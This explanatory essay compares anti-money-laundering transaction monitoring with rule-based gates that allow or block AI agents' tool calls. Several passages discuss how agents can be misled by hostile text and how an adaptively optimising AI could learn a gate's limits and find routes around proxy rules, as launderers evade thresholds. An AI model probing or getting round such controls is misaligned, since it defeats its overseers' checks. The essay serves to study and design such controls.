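# What anti-money-laundering transaction monitoring teaches about deterministic rule engines as AI controls

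## What are transaction monitoring and deterministic gates over AI actions?

Transaction monitoring is the automated review of customers' payments and deposits for signs of crime. It is part of anti-money-laundering (AML) work, the laws and bank procedures for detecting and reporting attempts to disguise the proceeds of crime. Banks do much of this monitoring with rule engines, software that applies fixed, written conditions to each case and always gives the same answer for the same input. Developers of AI systems now place rule engines of this kind between an AI model and its tools to allow or refuse each action before it takes effect. Banks have run their rules for decades against people who change their behaviour to avoid detection. Rules over AI actions are too recent to have such a history, so the banking record is useful for anticipating what may happen to them.

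### Money laundering and the two reporting duties

Money laundering means passing criminal proceeds through a series of transactions until they look like lawful income. US bank regulators set common standards through the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), whose *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA)/Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Examination Manual* describes three steps. Placement puts the money into the financial system, for instance through small cash deposits. Layering moves it, often by wire through several accounts and banks, until it is hard to trace. Integration makes it appear lawful, for instance through the purchase and resale of a house. The steps can overlap, and some may not involve cash.

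The Council of the EU, in *anti money laundering*, puts the amount that criminals launder each year at 2% to 5% of world economic output, or €715 billion to €1.87 trillion. Those sums imply a world economy of roughly €36 trillion, far smaller than today's, so the estimate is evidently old and shows little more than that the amounts are very large.

FFIEC considers placement the stage at which launderers are most vulnerable, and the oldest US anti-money-laundering duty concerns cash. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires banks to keep records and report to the Treasury. A federal regulation under that act, eCFR's *Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency*, requires a bank to file a currency transaction report (CTR) for each deposit, withdrawal, exchange or other transfer of more than $10,000 in cash, whether or not anyone suspects wrongdoing. The bank adds up a person's cash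 over one business day, so two deposits of $6,000 on the same day count as $12,000.

An obvious way to avoid the report is to split the cash, a practice known as structuring. Congress made it a crime in 1986. Under the definition from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that receives the reports, structuring can involve any amount of cash, at one or more banks, on one or more days, as long as the purpose is to evade the CTR.

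The other duty rests on judgement. Since 1996 US banks have used a common form, the suspicious activity report (SAR). eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* requires one only if the transaction, completed or attempted, involves at least $5,000, alone or combined with others. The bank must also know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, that someone is trying to hide that it does, that the customer arranged the transaction to evade the Bank Secrecy Act, that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose, or that it is out of character for that customer. In the last two cases, the bank must also have examined the facts and found no reasonable explanation.

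This last ground is the broadest, and no program can test for it directly. A bank can only write rules for signs that often accompany such a transaction, and a person must then decide whether the transaction meets the ground.

The bank generally must file within 30 calendar days of detection, or within 60 if it has not identified a suspect. If the matter is urgent, such as a laundering scheme still in progress, the bank must also telephone a law enforcement agency immediately.

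The dollar figures were still in force in mid-2026 but may change. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department was considering higher thresholds for both reports and might take into account how long a bank has known the customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). No change had followed by late November.

### From a payment to a report

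Suppose a customer deposits $9,000 in cash each day from Monday to Wednesday. No day's total passes $10,000, so the bank doesn't have to file a CTR. But the monitoring system, which draws on the bank's main transaction records, has a rule that looks for cash deposits just below the reporting line, and it creates an alert for someone to review. An analyst compares the deposits with what the bank knows about the customer. If the customer owns a restaurant that takes in that much cash, the analyst closes the alert. If nothing explains the money, the analyst opens a case, looks further into the account and outside sources, and writes a recommendation. A person or committee then makes the final decision on whether to file a SAR with FinCEN. FFIEC describes this sequence for bank examiners in *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, which counts the 30-day filing period from when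 a review finds the activity suspicious, not from when the system creates the alert.

A review can also start without an alert, when bank staff refer something they notice at the counter or when the bank receives a subpoena or other police inquiry. A transaction that matches a rule does not necessarily require a SAR. In answers issued jointly with the bank regulators, FinCEN (2025) told banks that deposits at or near $10,000 do not by themselves require one. The bank needs some reason to think that the customer is avoiding the CTR.

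### Gates over AI actions

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a system for running such agents and stresses that agents, unlike conventional chatbots, produce side effects, such as changing files, running commands, calling outside services or handing work to other agents. Each request to a tool is a tool call. A policy gate is a rule engine that allows, refuses or refers each tool call before it takes effect. Referring a call means holding it until a person confirms it.

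Suppose a passenger asks an airline's AI customer-service agent to cancel a booking. The agent looks up the booking and calls a tool to cancel it. If the tool checks only that the booking exists, it will cancel the ticket even when airline policy forbids it, without an error message. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) studied this kind of failure in a simulated airline in *Reason Less, Verify More*. With gpt-4o-mini, a small, older model, 78% of the failures they observed left the booking database wrong without an error from any tool. They added a gate that checks the fare type, the timing, the insurance and whether the passenger has already flown part of the trip before a cancellation goes through. If the booking doesn't qualify, the gate blocks the call and returns a reason, so the agent can try something else or explain the refusal to the passenger.

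The agent in this example had the airline's policy in its written instructions but did not always apply it, so the instructions alone were not enough. A separate check is also useful for security, because an agent reads web pages, documents and messages from strangers, and hostile text in any of these can lead it away from its instructions. Jin and colleagues therefore do not count natural-language instructions as a security boundary. In their design, the model proposes an action and separate software allows or blocks it.

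### What the two have in common, and where they part

Bank rules and policy gates both apply conditions that someone wrote in advance. FFIEC expects a bank's managers to document and be able to explain their thresholds, and an engineer can read a gate's conditions in its code. Some bank systems differ from gates because they adjust to an account's history or to the behaviour of similar customers, but the rule-based part of monitoring is fixed in the same sense as a gate.

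Fixed conditions give the same answer each time they are applied to the same case. Reddy and colleagues value this repeatability in a gate, and contrast it with using another AI model as judge, whose verdict can vary from one run to the next. Repeatability lets anyone, including a bank examiner or an engineer, rerun a case and see why it came out as it did. But the party under the rule can also learn from the repeated answers where the rule's limits are.

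Both systems leave an audit trail, but a bank's may be less complete. A bank must keep each SAR and its supporting documents for five years. The older text of the examination manual also calls for banks to record decisions not to file, but FinCEN and the regulators stated in 2025 that no rule requires this, so a bank may have few records of the suspicions it dismissed. Jin and colleagues propose a stricter design, in which the log should contain a decision for every tool call the agent attempts, including those the gate refuses.

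Transaction monitoring and gates differ mainly in timing. Most bank rules flag a transaction for review, usually after the money has moved. Staff may work from daily, monthly or rolling 30-day reports, and the filing period adds further delay. A gate can block an action because it runs before the action is carried out. Banks do block some payments, chiefly to comply with sanctions, but those requirements are separate from the Bank Secrecy Act.

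The consequences of a mistake depend on when the check happens. When a monitoring rule flags an honest customer, an analyst loses some time and the customer often notices nothing, but when a gate blocks a legitimate action, the work stops. A bank that overlooks a deposit on Monday may still see the pattern by Friday, whereas a harmful call that passes a gate isn't reviewed again unless someone has built a later check.

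A bank's monitoring rule also decides less than a gate does. It selects what a person will examine, and FFIEC calls the decision to file a suspicious activity report "an inherently subjective judgment". A gate decides whether the call goes ahead unless it refers the call to a person, so whoever writes its conditions has to settle in advance the questions that a bank leaves to its analysts.

Transaction monitoring and gates over AI actions also differ in what they reveal to the party being monitored. US regulations forbid a bank to disclose a SAR or anything that would reveal one, so a launderer whose deposits have triggered a rule gets no direct sign of it. An AI agent learns immediately when a gate refuses its action. *Sapien* (2026) describes a system that checks every proposed tool call and returns each denial to the agent, without involving the user, so that the agent can correct itself.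 This feedback helps an agent that has made an ordinary mistake, but it would also help anyone looking for a way around the rule.

### Direct limits and proxy rules

Rules differ in how closely they track the harm they are meant to prevent. A direct limit bounds the harm itself. For example, if a bank caps daily cash withdrawals on a card, a thief using that card cannot withdraw more than the cap in a day, whatever they do at the cash machine.

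A proxy rule reacts to a sign that usually goes with harm. One of FFIEC's example filters picks out cash transactions between $7,000 and $10,000. Depositing $8,000 is not wrong in itself, but people who structure their deposits often choose sums just under the $10,000 reporting line. A launderer who learns of the filter can avoid it by depositing $6,500 at a time. The bank can add another filter, such as one that totals many $3,000 transactions over 15 days, but that is also a proxy, with thresholds a launderer can avoid. A customer may lawfully deposit $50,000 in cash, which the bank will simply report, so the $10,000 line is not a direct limit.

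The gates in the airline study show the same contrast. One blocks any change to the number of passengers on a booking, which the airline's policy forbids. This is a direct limit, because the code checks for exactly what the airline wants to prevent. Another blocks any change to a record that the agent has not read during the session. This is a proxy rule, because changing an unread record is a sign of carelessness but does no harm in itself. An agent can satisfy the rule by opening the record and ignoring its contents.

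Direct limits also have gaps. The thief can withdraw the capped amount every day until the bank cancels the card, and a cap suits only harms that someone can count at the moment of the action. Laundering is seldom that kind of harm, because a payment is criminal due to where the money came from, which the payment itself does not show. This is probably why AML rules rely so heavily on proxies. How much of the banking experience applies to AI agents will depend a good deal on how far their harms can be limited directly.

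A well-built gate can guarantee that the conditions written into it are enforced. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a gate whose guarantee rests on Lean, a system for computer-checked proofs. The agent cannot make a change that the written policy denies, provided that the gate reads the true state of the system and every consequential tool call passes through it. But the guarantee covers only the written policy, which may leave open another route to the same harm.

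Whether the party under the rule will look for that route depends on what kind of party it is. Jin and colleagues treat the AI model as an unreliable component that can misunderstand a policy or be misled by hostile text, but explicitly not as a malicious one. Banks have to assume that some customers study the monitoring rules. An AI system could come to behave like those customers without any malice through adaptive optimisation, which means repeatedly adjusting its behaviour to score better on a goal, given how the rules respond. We should therefore ask whether fixed rules keep working once the monitored party adapts to them, first in the banking record and then for the gates.

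## How does a bank's rule engine decide what to flag?

A monitoring rule can test only the data that reaches it, and most of that data comes from other systems. The bank's core system holds the accounts, and payment systems record the transfers. A regular job copies the fields the rules need, puts them in a common format and loads them into the monitoring software. Hong Kong's banking supervisor, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), reviewed this process from end to end at banks it supervises. Its *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024) lists the usual fields: the customer's name and account number, the amount, date and type of the transaction, and the name and country of the other party.

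If a field gets lost on the way to the monitoring system, the rule may still run without an error and produce no alert. The HKMA had earlier found that a few banks failed to account for critical data while changing their core systems, a mistake that can leave long gaps in monitoring. Most of the banks it reviewed now compare the records in their source systems with those in the monitoring system, some daily.

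### Customer groups and scenarios

The bank next divides its customers into groups, because a sum that is odd for a student may be routine for a supermarket. Typical groups are personal customers, wealthy individuals, small and medium firms, large corporations and financial institutions. A bank may split each group again by risk rating and give riskier customers tighter thresholds. HKMA found that poor grouping had led to more false alerts in some cases, and warned that it may also leave some higher risks unmonitored.

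A scenario is one monitoring rule, made of a pattern, a threshold, a time window and a customer group. *JevRisk* (2026), a study of financial risk assessment with a language model, gives several such rules in full. One counts cash deposits of at least $9,000 but below $10,000. Others identify customers who made 11 or more cash deposits, or who received electronic transfers from nine or more different senders. Another identifies accounts that money merely passes through, where incoming and outgoing totals differ by no more than 10% and the volume is above the median.

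### A cash-deposit rule worked by hand

The hypothetical rule below combines two FFIEC filters. One flags cash amounts just under the reporting threshold, and the other flags sums that add up to a larger total, such as $30,000, over 15 days.

```
Each evening, for every customer in the groups
"personal" and "small business":

  D = cash deposits in the last 15 days, on all of
      the customer's accounts, each from $7,000 to $10,000

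  IF   the number of deposits in D is at least 4
  AND  the total of D is at least $30,000
  THEN create an alert
```

Suppose a grocer deposits the shop's takings every Monday and Friday. Another customer has $37,700 in cash from an undeclared source and deposits it alternately in two personal accounts, A and B. Day 1 is a Monday, and neither customer made cash deposits in the weeks before it.

| Day | Grocer's deposit | Grocer's count and total | Splitter's deposit | Splitter's count and total |
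|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8,400 | 1, $8,400 | | |
| 2 | | | $9,500 (A) | 1, $9,500 |
| 3 | | | $9,200 (B) | 2, $18,700 |
| 5 | $7,300 | 2, $15,700 | | |
| 8 | $8,900 | 3, $24,600 | $9,600 (A) | 3, $28,300 |
| 10 | | | $9,400 (B) | 4, $37,700: alert |
| 12 | $7,600 | 4, $32,200: alert | | |

Neither customer deposits more than $10,000 in a day, so the bank files no currency transaction report on either. Both trigger the rule because they meet its conditions. The grocer's cash came from selling groceries and the splitter's did not, but a deposit record has no field for the source of the cash.

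The splitter's alert depends on adding up deposits across accounts. Account A received two deposits totalling $19,100 and account B two totalling $18,600, so a rule that checked each account separately would not have created an alert. To link the accounts, the bank needs something they share, such as the customer's name, tax number or number in the bank's own files, which FFIEC mentions. If the splitter gives half the cash to a friend to deposit in the friend's own account, the bank may have no way to link the two accounts.

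Exempting customers whose deposits match their declared turnover could stop the bank from flagging the grocer, but it would also exempt a grocer who adds drug money to the till and declares a turnover to match. Relying on an account's own history has a similar weakness. FFIEC gives the example of a cheque-cashing business, which would normally withdraw cash to pay its customers. If one has always deposited large sums of cash instead, its latest deposits fit its history but are still unusual for that kind of business.

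### From alert to report

The grocer's alert will also come back. Any 15 days contain at least four of the shop's deposits, so as long as takings don't fall, the rule's conditions are met every evening. A bank therefore needs a way to suppress repeats. It can add new matches to an alert that is still open, or hold back alerts for a period after an analyst has cleared the customer. It can also keep a whitelist of transactions and counterparties that reviewers consider harmless. Deloitte's *Optimizing rule-based transaction monitoring systems*, a consultancy paper on German banks, proposes maintaining this list with machine learning. Suppression saves a lot of work, but the rule won't catch a cleared customer who starts laundering while alerts are held back, unless the bank also sets a condition for resuming them early, such as a jump in deposits.

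Some banks triage alerts automatically before an analyst sees them. One bank in HKMA's review trained a machine-learning model to give each alert a risk score. Staff reviewed the high-scoring alerts. The system closed the low-scoring ones, and staff checked a sample of them. The bank tracked the percentage of alerts that the system had wrongly closed, but the accuracy of that figure depends on how well the sample represents the other closed alerts.

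European supervisors plan to limit this practice. AMLA (2026), the EU's anti-money-laundering authority, consulted over the summer on draft monitoring guidelines. Under the draft, according to the law firm CMS's *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR*, firms should close outputs automatically only where automated analysis shows no sign of suspicious or unusual activity and no other material risk indicator. AMLA expected to finish the guidelines in the last quarter of 2026.

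Human review often has several levels. *Scalable Graph Learning for Anti-Money Laundering* (2018) describes how a US bank might hire a company in India for the first level. That company flags transactions above $10,000, near misses such as $9,999, and series such as five transactions of $2,000 within 24 hours. The series totals exactly $10,000, just too little for a currency transaction report. An analyst at the next level looks briefly at each flag and decides whether to pass it to the bank's headquarters.

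Govind Nair's *10 Principles for Better Transaction Monitoring* (INFORMS, 2025) treats an investigation as a test of the hypothesis that the customer did what the red flag describes. Nair considers a match with a red flag necessary for suspicion but not sufficient. The analyst would compare the grocer's deposits with what a shop of that size sells, and would want to know why the splitter alternates between two accounts. US regulators confirmed in September 2026 that a bank may ask a customer about the source of funds as long as it does not reveal a SAR, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

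The review of the grocer's alert would probably end there. The splitter's case would go to the person or committee that decides whether to file a report. The likely reason for filing would be that the customer arranged the deposits to evade the Bank Secrecy Act, which is reportable even if the cash is lawful. The bank does not have to prove an underlying crime, because FFIEC leaves that investigation to law enforcement.

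### How banks set the thresholds

Some thresholds come from the law, such as the $10,000 upper limit in the worked rule, which is the legal reporting threshold. The HKMA found no standard method for setting the others, but banks commonly used statistics on past transactions, setting the threshold at a certain percentile or a certain number of standard deviations above the average.

*JevRisk* sets its limits of 11 cash deposits and nine senders at the 95th percentile among customers who used the channel at all. A limit set this way picks out roughly the top 5% of that group, whether or not anyone in it launders money. It identifies unusual customers, and the bank has to assume that unusual customers are more often criminal.

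Standard deviations can mislead in another way, because payments do not follow a bell curve. Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer (2023), in *Searching for Smurfs*, found that transactions at a Danish bank were close to log-normal, a distribution with many small amounts and a few enormous ones. With the spread they report for one type of transaction, a threshold three standard deviations above the average would flag about 0.7% of transactions. A bank that assumed a bell curve would expect to flag 0.13%, less than a fifth as many.

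In principle a bank could calculate the best line. Deloitte pictures normal and suspicious activity as two overlapping curves, so that any threshold leaves some suspicious transactions below it and some normal ones above. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as

*p* × *M* > *R*

where *p* is the share of suspicious transactions in the next slice below the line, *M* is the cost of missing one and *R* is the cost of reviewing a transaction. A bank can measure *R* from its analysts' hours. Nobody can put a reliable figure on *M*, since there is no fixed fine for a missed launderer and the harm to society is harder still to price. Deloitte concludes that the choice is usually "rather subjective and informal", and banks fall back on tests of the thresholds they already have.

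### What the tests can reveal

In a below-the-line test, the bank temporarily lowers a threshold and has analysts review the extra matches. In the example rule, it might lower the floor for a single deposit from $7,000 to $6,000. If some of the new matches warrant a SAR, the old floor was probably too high.

A test that finds nothing suspicious is harder to interpret. Suppose the lower floor produces 20,000 new matches and analysts review a random 200 without finding anything suspicious. By a standard rule of thumb, the true share of suspicious matches could still be as high as 3/200, or 1.5%, at 95% confidence, which would be 300 of the 20,000. The test also covers only the band between the two floors, so it cannot find someone who deposits $3,000 at a time or moves the money by wire. And the bank has an interest in finding few suspicious matches, because each one is a reason to lower the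 threshold and hire more analysts. Deloitte warns that the wish to keep costs down can influence how reviewers judge these cases.

An above-the-line test examines the alerts that a higher threshold would remove. With a floor of $8,000, the grocer has only two deposits that count by day 12, so he no longer triggers the rule, while the splitter still does. The change removes a false alert without losing a report, but the test covers only past alerts, and a launderer who deposits $7,500 next month would go unnoticed. Deloitte adds that if a bank regularly misses suspicious activity after raising a threshold, supervisors may treat the misses as systematic and fine the bank.

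Banks also replay old transactions through a new rule to see whether it would have caught the cases they reported. This helps them avoid adopting a rule that misses cases the old rules caught. It is much less useful for judging whether the rule would catch laundering that the bank never noticed, because in most countries a bank knows only of the suspicious transactions it identified itself. A past report also shows only that the bank was suspicious, not that a crime occurred, and Jensen and colleagues note that authorities give banks little feedback on how they design their systems. The most informative old cases are probably those that began with a cashier's tip or a subpoena, since the rules played no part in finding them.

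These tests are meaningful only if the software does what its specification describes. The HKMA checked this by rebuilding banks' scenarios from their written specifications and comparing the alerts with those from the live systems. Most scenarios worked as intended. Such a functional test can detect a wrongly entered threshold or a transaction code missing from a rule, but not whether the rule is well designed.

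If two rules cover the same kind of laundering, a bank may be able to loosen one rule's threshold safely only because the other's is tight, and testing each rule alone would not show this. All of these tests look back over a limited period. The banks HKMA reviewed repeated their reviews every 12 to 24 months, and some added extra reviews when alert volumes surged or a new laundering method appeared.

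### Why banks and supervisors value fixed rules

Banks rely on fixed rules, even though the evidence for any particular threshold can be weak, largely because they must be able to show afterwards how they decided what to flag. An auditor can trace the splitter's alert to four deposits, the deposits to a written condition, and the condition to the $10,000 reporting duty and the ban on evading it.

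The analyst can also see from the rule that fired what to investigate. A machine-learning model may combine signals from many red flags into one score. Software can estimate how much each input contributed to that score, but the INFORMS article argues that investigators without technical training find such estimates hard to interpret, since they describe statistical associations rather than reasons for suspicion.

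Supervisors have built these expectations into their rules. Deloitte reports that German regulation prohibits "blackbox" technology in monitoring, so the supervisor must always be able to understand how a system works. It also reports that gaps in a bank's documentation can lead to fines. Under AMLA's draft, firms may use manual or automated monitoring if it is explainable, tested, documented and proportionate to their risks.

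New York turned such demands into a detailed regulation known as Part 504. It took effect in January 2017 and applies to institutions under the state's Department of Financial Services. Its text, which the legal publisher Justia reproduces as it stood in March 2024, requires a monitoring programme based on the institution's own risk assessment, with scenarios and threshold amounts designed to detect laundering. The institution must

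- identify its data sources and check that the data arrive complete and accurate;
- test the whole chain before and after it goes live, including the scenario logic;
- document its scenarios with their assumptions, parameters and thresholds;
- write down how staff investigate alerts and who decides on them;
- analyse continually whether the rules and thresholds are still relevant;
- control and audit changes, and provide enough money and qualified people.

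An institution that finds a serious weakness must record it along with the planned repair, and have the record ready for the state's inspectors.

Part 504 also makes named people accountable. Each year the board or a senior officer must confirm to the department that, to the best of their knowledge, the programme complies, and that they took all necessary steps to establish this. *NYDFS Issues Regulation Addressing Anti-Money Laundering Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Requirements* (2016), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, gives 15 April 2018 as the first deadline and notes that institutions must keep the supporting records for five years. WilmerHale (2016), another law firm, explains that the final rule is softer than the proposal, which strictly required the listed features. The final rule requires them only where relevant, in a programme "reasonably designed" for its purpose.

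Part 504 does not require fixed rules, and it allows manual monitoring. But an officer who has to sign off on a system every year will find written conditions easier to vouch for than a model that few people in the bank understand. The regulation also sets no minimum for how much laundering a programme must catch, so a bank can meet every requirement with rules that catch very little. A minimum would be hard to enforce because nobody knows how much laundering takes place.

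US federal guidance gives fixed rules a further advantage. In April 2026 the bank regulators, including the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), revised their advice on managing the risk of faulty models. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes "deterministic rule-based processes" from its definition of a model if no statistical, economic or financial theory underlies them. A rule built around the $10,000 reporting line probably falls outside the guidance, but one with a threshold set at the 95th percentile of a peer group may fall within it. The guidance is not binding, and FFIEC's manual still calls for independent validation of both kinds of monitoring system.

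The demand for proof can also lead banks to keep useless rules. Nair writes that institutions often do things that don't work "just to placate regulators", and cites a complaint by the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large banks, about having to demonstrate coverage of red flags that lead to almost no escalations. Keeping such a rule is easier to defend to an examiner than removing it. Regulations that federal agencies proposed in April and July 2026 may weaken this incentive. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, banks would direct resources to higher-risk customers and activities, and the Federal Reserve and the other agencies would concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures instead of isolated technical ones.

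## Why are most alerts false, and what does that cost?

Most alerts are false mainly because laundering is rare. Suppose that 1,000 of a bank's 10 million transactions are laundering, and that a rule catches 600 of them. If the rule also wrongly flags only 0.1% of the other 9,999,000 transactions, it produces 9,999 false alerts, so 94% of its 10,599 alerts are false.

### The arithmetic of rare events

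The mix of true and false alerts depends on how well the rule discriminates and on how common laundering is:

true alerts / false alerts = (*c* / *f*) × (*b* / (1 − *b*))

*c* is the share of laundering that the rule catches, *f* is the share of honest transactions that it wrongly flags, and *b* is the base rate, the share of all transactions that are laundering. In the example, *c*/*f* is 60% divided by 0.1%, or 600, so a laundering transaction is 600 times as likely to trigger the rule as an honest one. But honest transactions outnumber laundering transactions by 9,999 to 1, so the rule produces about six true alerts for every 100 false ones.

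The table changes one or two of these numbers at a time and keeps the total at 10 million transactions.

| Case | Laundering transactions | True alerts | False alerts | False alarm share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 1,000 | 600 | 9,999 | 94% |
| Rule catches all laundering | 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,999 | 91% |
| Rule wrongly flags only 0.01% | 1,000 | 600 | 1,000 | 62% |
| Rule wrongly flags 0.01% but catches only 30% | 1,000 | 300 | 1,000 | 77% |
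| Laundering is ten times as common | 10,000 | 6,000 | 9,990 | 62% |
| Laundering is a tenth as common | 100 | 60 | 10,000 | 99% |

Catching every launderer would hardly lower the false alarm share, because the false alerts would remain. Flagging fewer honest customers lowers it much more, but banks often do this by raising a threshold, which also misses more laundering, as in the fourth row. A manager who watched only the false alarm share might see its fall from 94% to 77% as progress, even though missed laundering transactions rose from 400 to 700.

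People easily overlook the base rate. The INFORMS article on monitoring illustrates this with a 99% accurate test for a disease that 1% of people have. Out of 10,000 people, the test flags 99 of the 100 who are ill and 99 of the 9,900 who are healthy, so a positive result is wrong half the time. In the article's bank example, laundering is 100 times rarer than the disease. The same arithmetic would apply to a policy gate that refers an AI agent's tool calls to a person, if harmful calls are as rare.

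### Two figures with the same name

In statistics, the false positive rate is the share of honest cases that a test wrongly flags, which is 0.1% in the example. Banks usually use the term to mean the false alarm share, which is 94% in the example. *The Future of Transaction Monitoring* (Redhead, 2021), a paper for the research institute of Swift, the network that carries payment messages between banks, defines it this way, as the proportion of alerts that investigators consider neither unusual nor suspicious.

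A "95% false positive rate" can be misread to mean that the rules flag nearly every honest customer. The confusion also makes improvements hard to judge. If a bank halved its false alerts, as vendors of machine-learning systems often promise, the example rule would produce about 5,000 false alerts instead of 9,999. Analysts would have roughly half as much work, but the share of alerts that are false would fall only from 94% to 89%. A claim to have "cut false positives by half" should therefore come with alert counts from before and after, and evidence that the system still catches as much laundering.

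### What banks report about their alerts

Redhead estimates that roughly 70% to 95% of alerts are false alarms and that 2% to 10% lead to a suspicious activity report, a share called the conversion rate. The false alarm range draws on publications by the consultancies PwC (2010), Bain (2018), EY (2018) and McKinsey (2020). The bankers, police, regulators and other specialists Redhead interviewed in 2020 most often quoted a false alarm range of 80% to 90%, though two compliance professionals had seen conversion rates of 20% to 30%.

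The popular figure of 95% is the top of Redhead's range. It is hard to trace beyond these consultancy estimates, none of which is an official statistic. EY, for instance, interviewed banks that had attended a roundtable it hosted. EY (2018) found no improvement in conversion rates since 2014. A single percentage for the whole industry also hides most of the variation between kinds of business. According to Redhead, EY's conversion rates ranged from 0.2% in capital markets and 1% in wealth management to 5% for corporate customers and 14% in retail banking.

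*Getting to Effectiveness*, the Bank Policy Institute's survey of US banks, also suggests that most alerts are false. The 19 banks surveyed reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 SARs, or about one SAR for every 25 alerts. The implied false-alert rate of 96% is only approximate, because several alerts on one customer can lead to a single SAR, and some SARs begin with a tip from staff instead of an alert. The institute is also a trade association for banks that want a lighter compliance burden. Still, these problems would have to distort the figures greatly for most of the alerts to be true.

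Alerts from employees are much more likely to lead to a report. Redhead's interviewees estimated that 50% to 60% of the cases referred by branch and other front-office staff do. A cashier can see how a customer behaves and ask a question before referring anyone, so far fewer honest customers are referred to investigators. Monitoring software has only data to work from, usually from a single bank. Redhead considers this the main reason for poor alerts, more than bad management, although some medium-sized firms had left their software on its default settings.

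### What nobody can measure

These figures describe what banks decided, and nobody knows how many of the decisions were right. An alert counts as false when an analyst closes it, but the analyst may have believed a launderer's plausible lie. Nor does a filed report prove that a crime took place.

In the example, the bank would see 10,599 alerts. Suppose its analysts recognise 450 of the 600 true ones and mistakenly report 150 honest customers. They file 600 reports, a conversion rate of 5.7%. Perfect analysts would have achieved the same rate, so the bank cannot detect the 300 mistakes from the conversion rate. The bank also has no record of the 400 laundering transactions that never triggered the rule, so it cannot calculate the base rate or what share of laundering it catches.

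Banks get worse feedback on money laundering than on other kinds of financial crime. A European investigator told Redhead that "launderers don't leave a calling card". By contrast, a fraud victim usually complains, and a bank can check whether a customer is the person on a sanctions list.

A bank can also raise its conversion rate without detecting more crime. If it reports 30% of its alerts instead of 5%, the rate rises sixfold, even if all the extra reports concern honest customers.

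### The cost of reviewing alerts

The banks in the 2017 survey employed over 14,000 people on anti-money-laundering compliance and spent about $2.4 billion. That comes to $150 per alert, which is too high because the money also pays for other work, such as checking customers' identities. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed 11 banks and found that reporting suspicious and other activity made up an average of 28% of their direct compliance costs in 2018. If that share held for the banks in the survey, they spent about $42 per alert and $1,050 per SAR. These are rough estimates, since GAO's 28% includes the cost of cash reports and its sample included much smaller banks.

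Estimates for the whole industry are less reliable. Redhead multiplies a worldwide compliance cost of $180.9 billion by a 30% share to get more than $54 billion a year. The cost figure comes from a study by LexisNexis, which sells compliance products, and the share comes from an earlier European one.

Most of the money spent on alerts pays for staff to handle them. A specialist at a software vendor told Redhead that over 90% of an alert's cost typically comes from handling it rather than producing it. This gives banks a reason to raise thresholds until they have only as many alerts as their staff can handle, and US authorities have fined banks for doing so.

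### How much the police use the reports

Redhead cites a 2017 study by Europol, the EU's police agency, which found that only about 10% of the reports reaching the authorities in EU countries were likely to be immediately useful to investigators. The authorities kept most of the others for possible later use. Former senior police officials whom Redhead interviewed for a 2019 study put the figure at 1% to 2%, but these were personal estimates, because police forces seldom track what becomes of a report.

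Another often-quoted figure from the Bank Policy Institute survey is that a median of 4% of SARs led to a police inquiry, among the banks that recorded such inquiries. American Banker's *Is there a better way to fight money laundering?* reported this as law enforcement following up on only 4% of the 640,000 SARs, which a median across some of the banks cannot support. Inquiries are also a poor measure of how often SARs are used, since investigators can read a report in the government's database without contacting the bank.

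Official figures show that SARs often help investigators. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), financial institutions filed 4.8 million SARs that year, up from 4.3 million in 2022, and authorised users searched the database of Bank Secrecy Act reports more than 63.9 million times. IRS criminal investigators are among the heaviest users. The IRS (2026) reported that almost 89% of their investigations that year had at least one filing on the main subject, but only 11.7% began with a filing. So the reports help with open cases far more often than they start new ones.

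Those percentages measure investigations. The share of reports that prove useful is probably much lower. FinCEN lists about 20,000 SARs from 2025 that named subjects of investigations in five FBI programmes, or 0.4% of the year's total. That figure excludes every other agency and any use in later years, so it is far from a complete count.

Cash reports show a similar pattern. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's portal to open about 5.4% of the CTRs filed from 2014 to 2023. Financial institutions file CTRs whether or not they suspect a crime, so the figure does not measure the quality of monitoring rules. It also does not show which reports are unnecessary. In nearly half of the investigations that the IRS opened in 2025, the main subject had a CTR for less than $20,000.

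Critics and defenders of the system disagree about the value of using reports in open cases. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Anthony (2026) argues in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* that if reports mostly help after the police have noticed a crime, the police could get the same information with a warrant. Anthony recounts that William Fox, a former FinCEN director, once asked what the FBI did with the data and learned that it was a good place to find a suspect's verified name and address. The 275 in the title is an estimate of IRS investigations that began with a SAR. Including other filings would raise it to about 308, which is still tiny beside 28.7 million reports, but the IRS is only one of hundreds of agencies with access.

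In FinCEN's own survey, 90% of users said the data helped them identify new leads. About 1,400 people answered, and FinCEN warns that the low response rate may limit the usefulness of the results. People who find the database helpful may also be more likely to have answered.

### Takáts's "crying wolf" model

Banks face penalties for failing to report laundering, but not for reporting honest customers. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, worked out what this imbalance does to the information in the reports. The model has a bank, a government and a single transaction, and it proceeds in five steps:

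1. The transaction is laundering with probability *α*.
2. The bank can pay to monitor it. If it does, it receives a signal, high or low, which is correct with probability *δ*.
3. The bank decides whether to file a report, at a cost *c*. The report cannot convey how strong the suspicion is.
4. The government sees only whether the bank filed, and decides how hard to investigate.
5. If the investigation exposes laundering that the bank did not report, the government imposes a fine *F*.

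After a low signal, the transaction is probably honest, but some chance of laundering remains. Call that chance *β*, and let *I* be the probability that the government exposes laundering in an unreported transaction. A bank that stays silent can expect to pay *β* × *I* × *F* on average. It will therefore report even a transaction that looks innocent if

*β* × *I* × *F* > *c*

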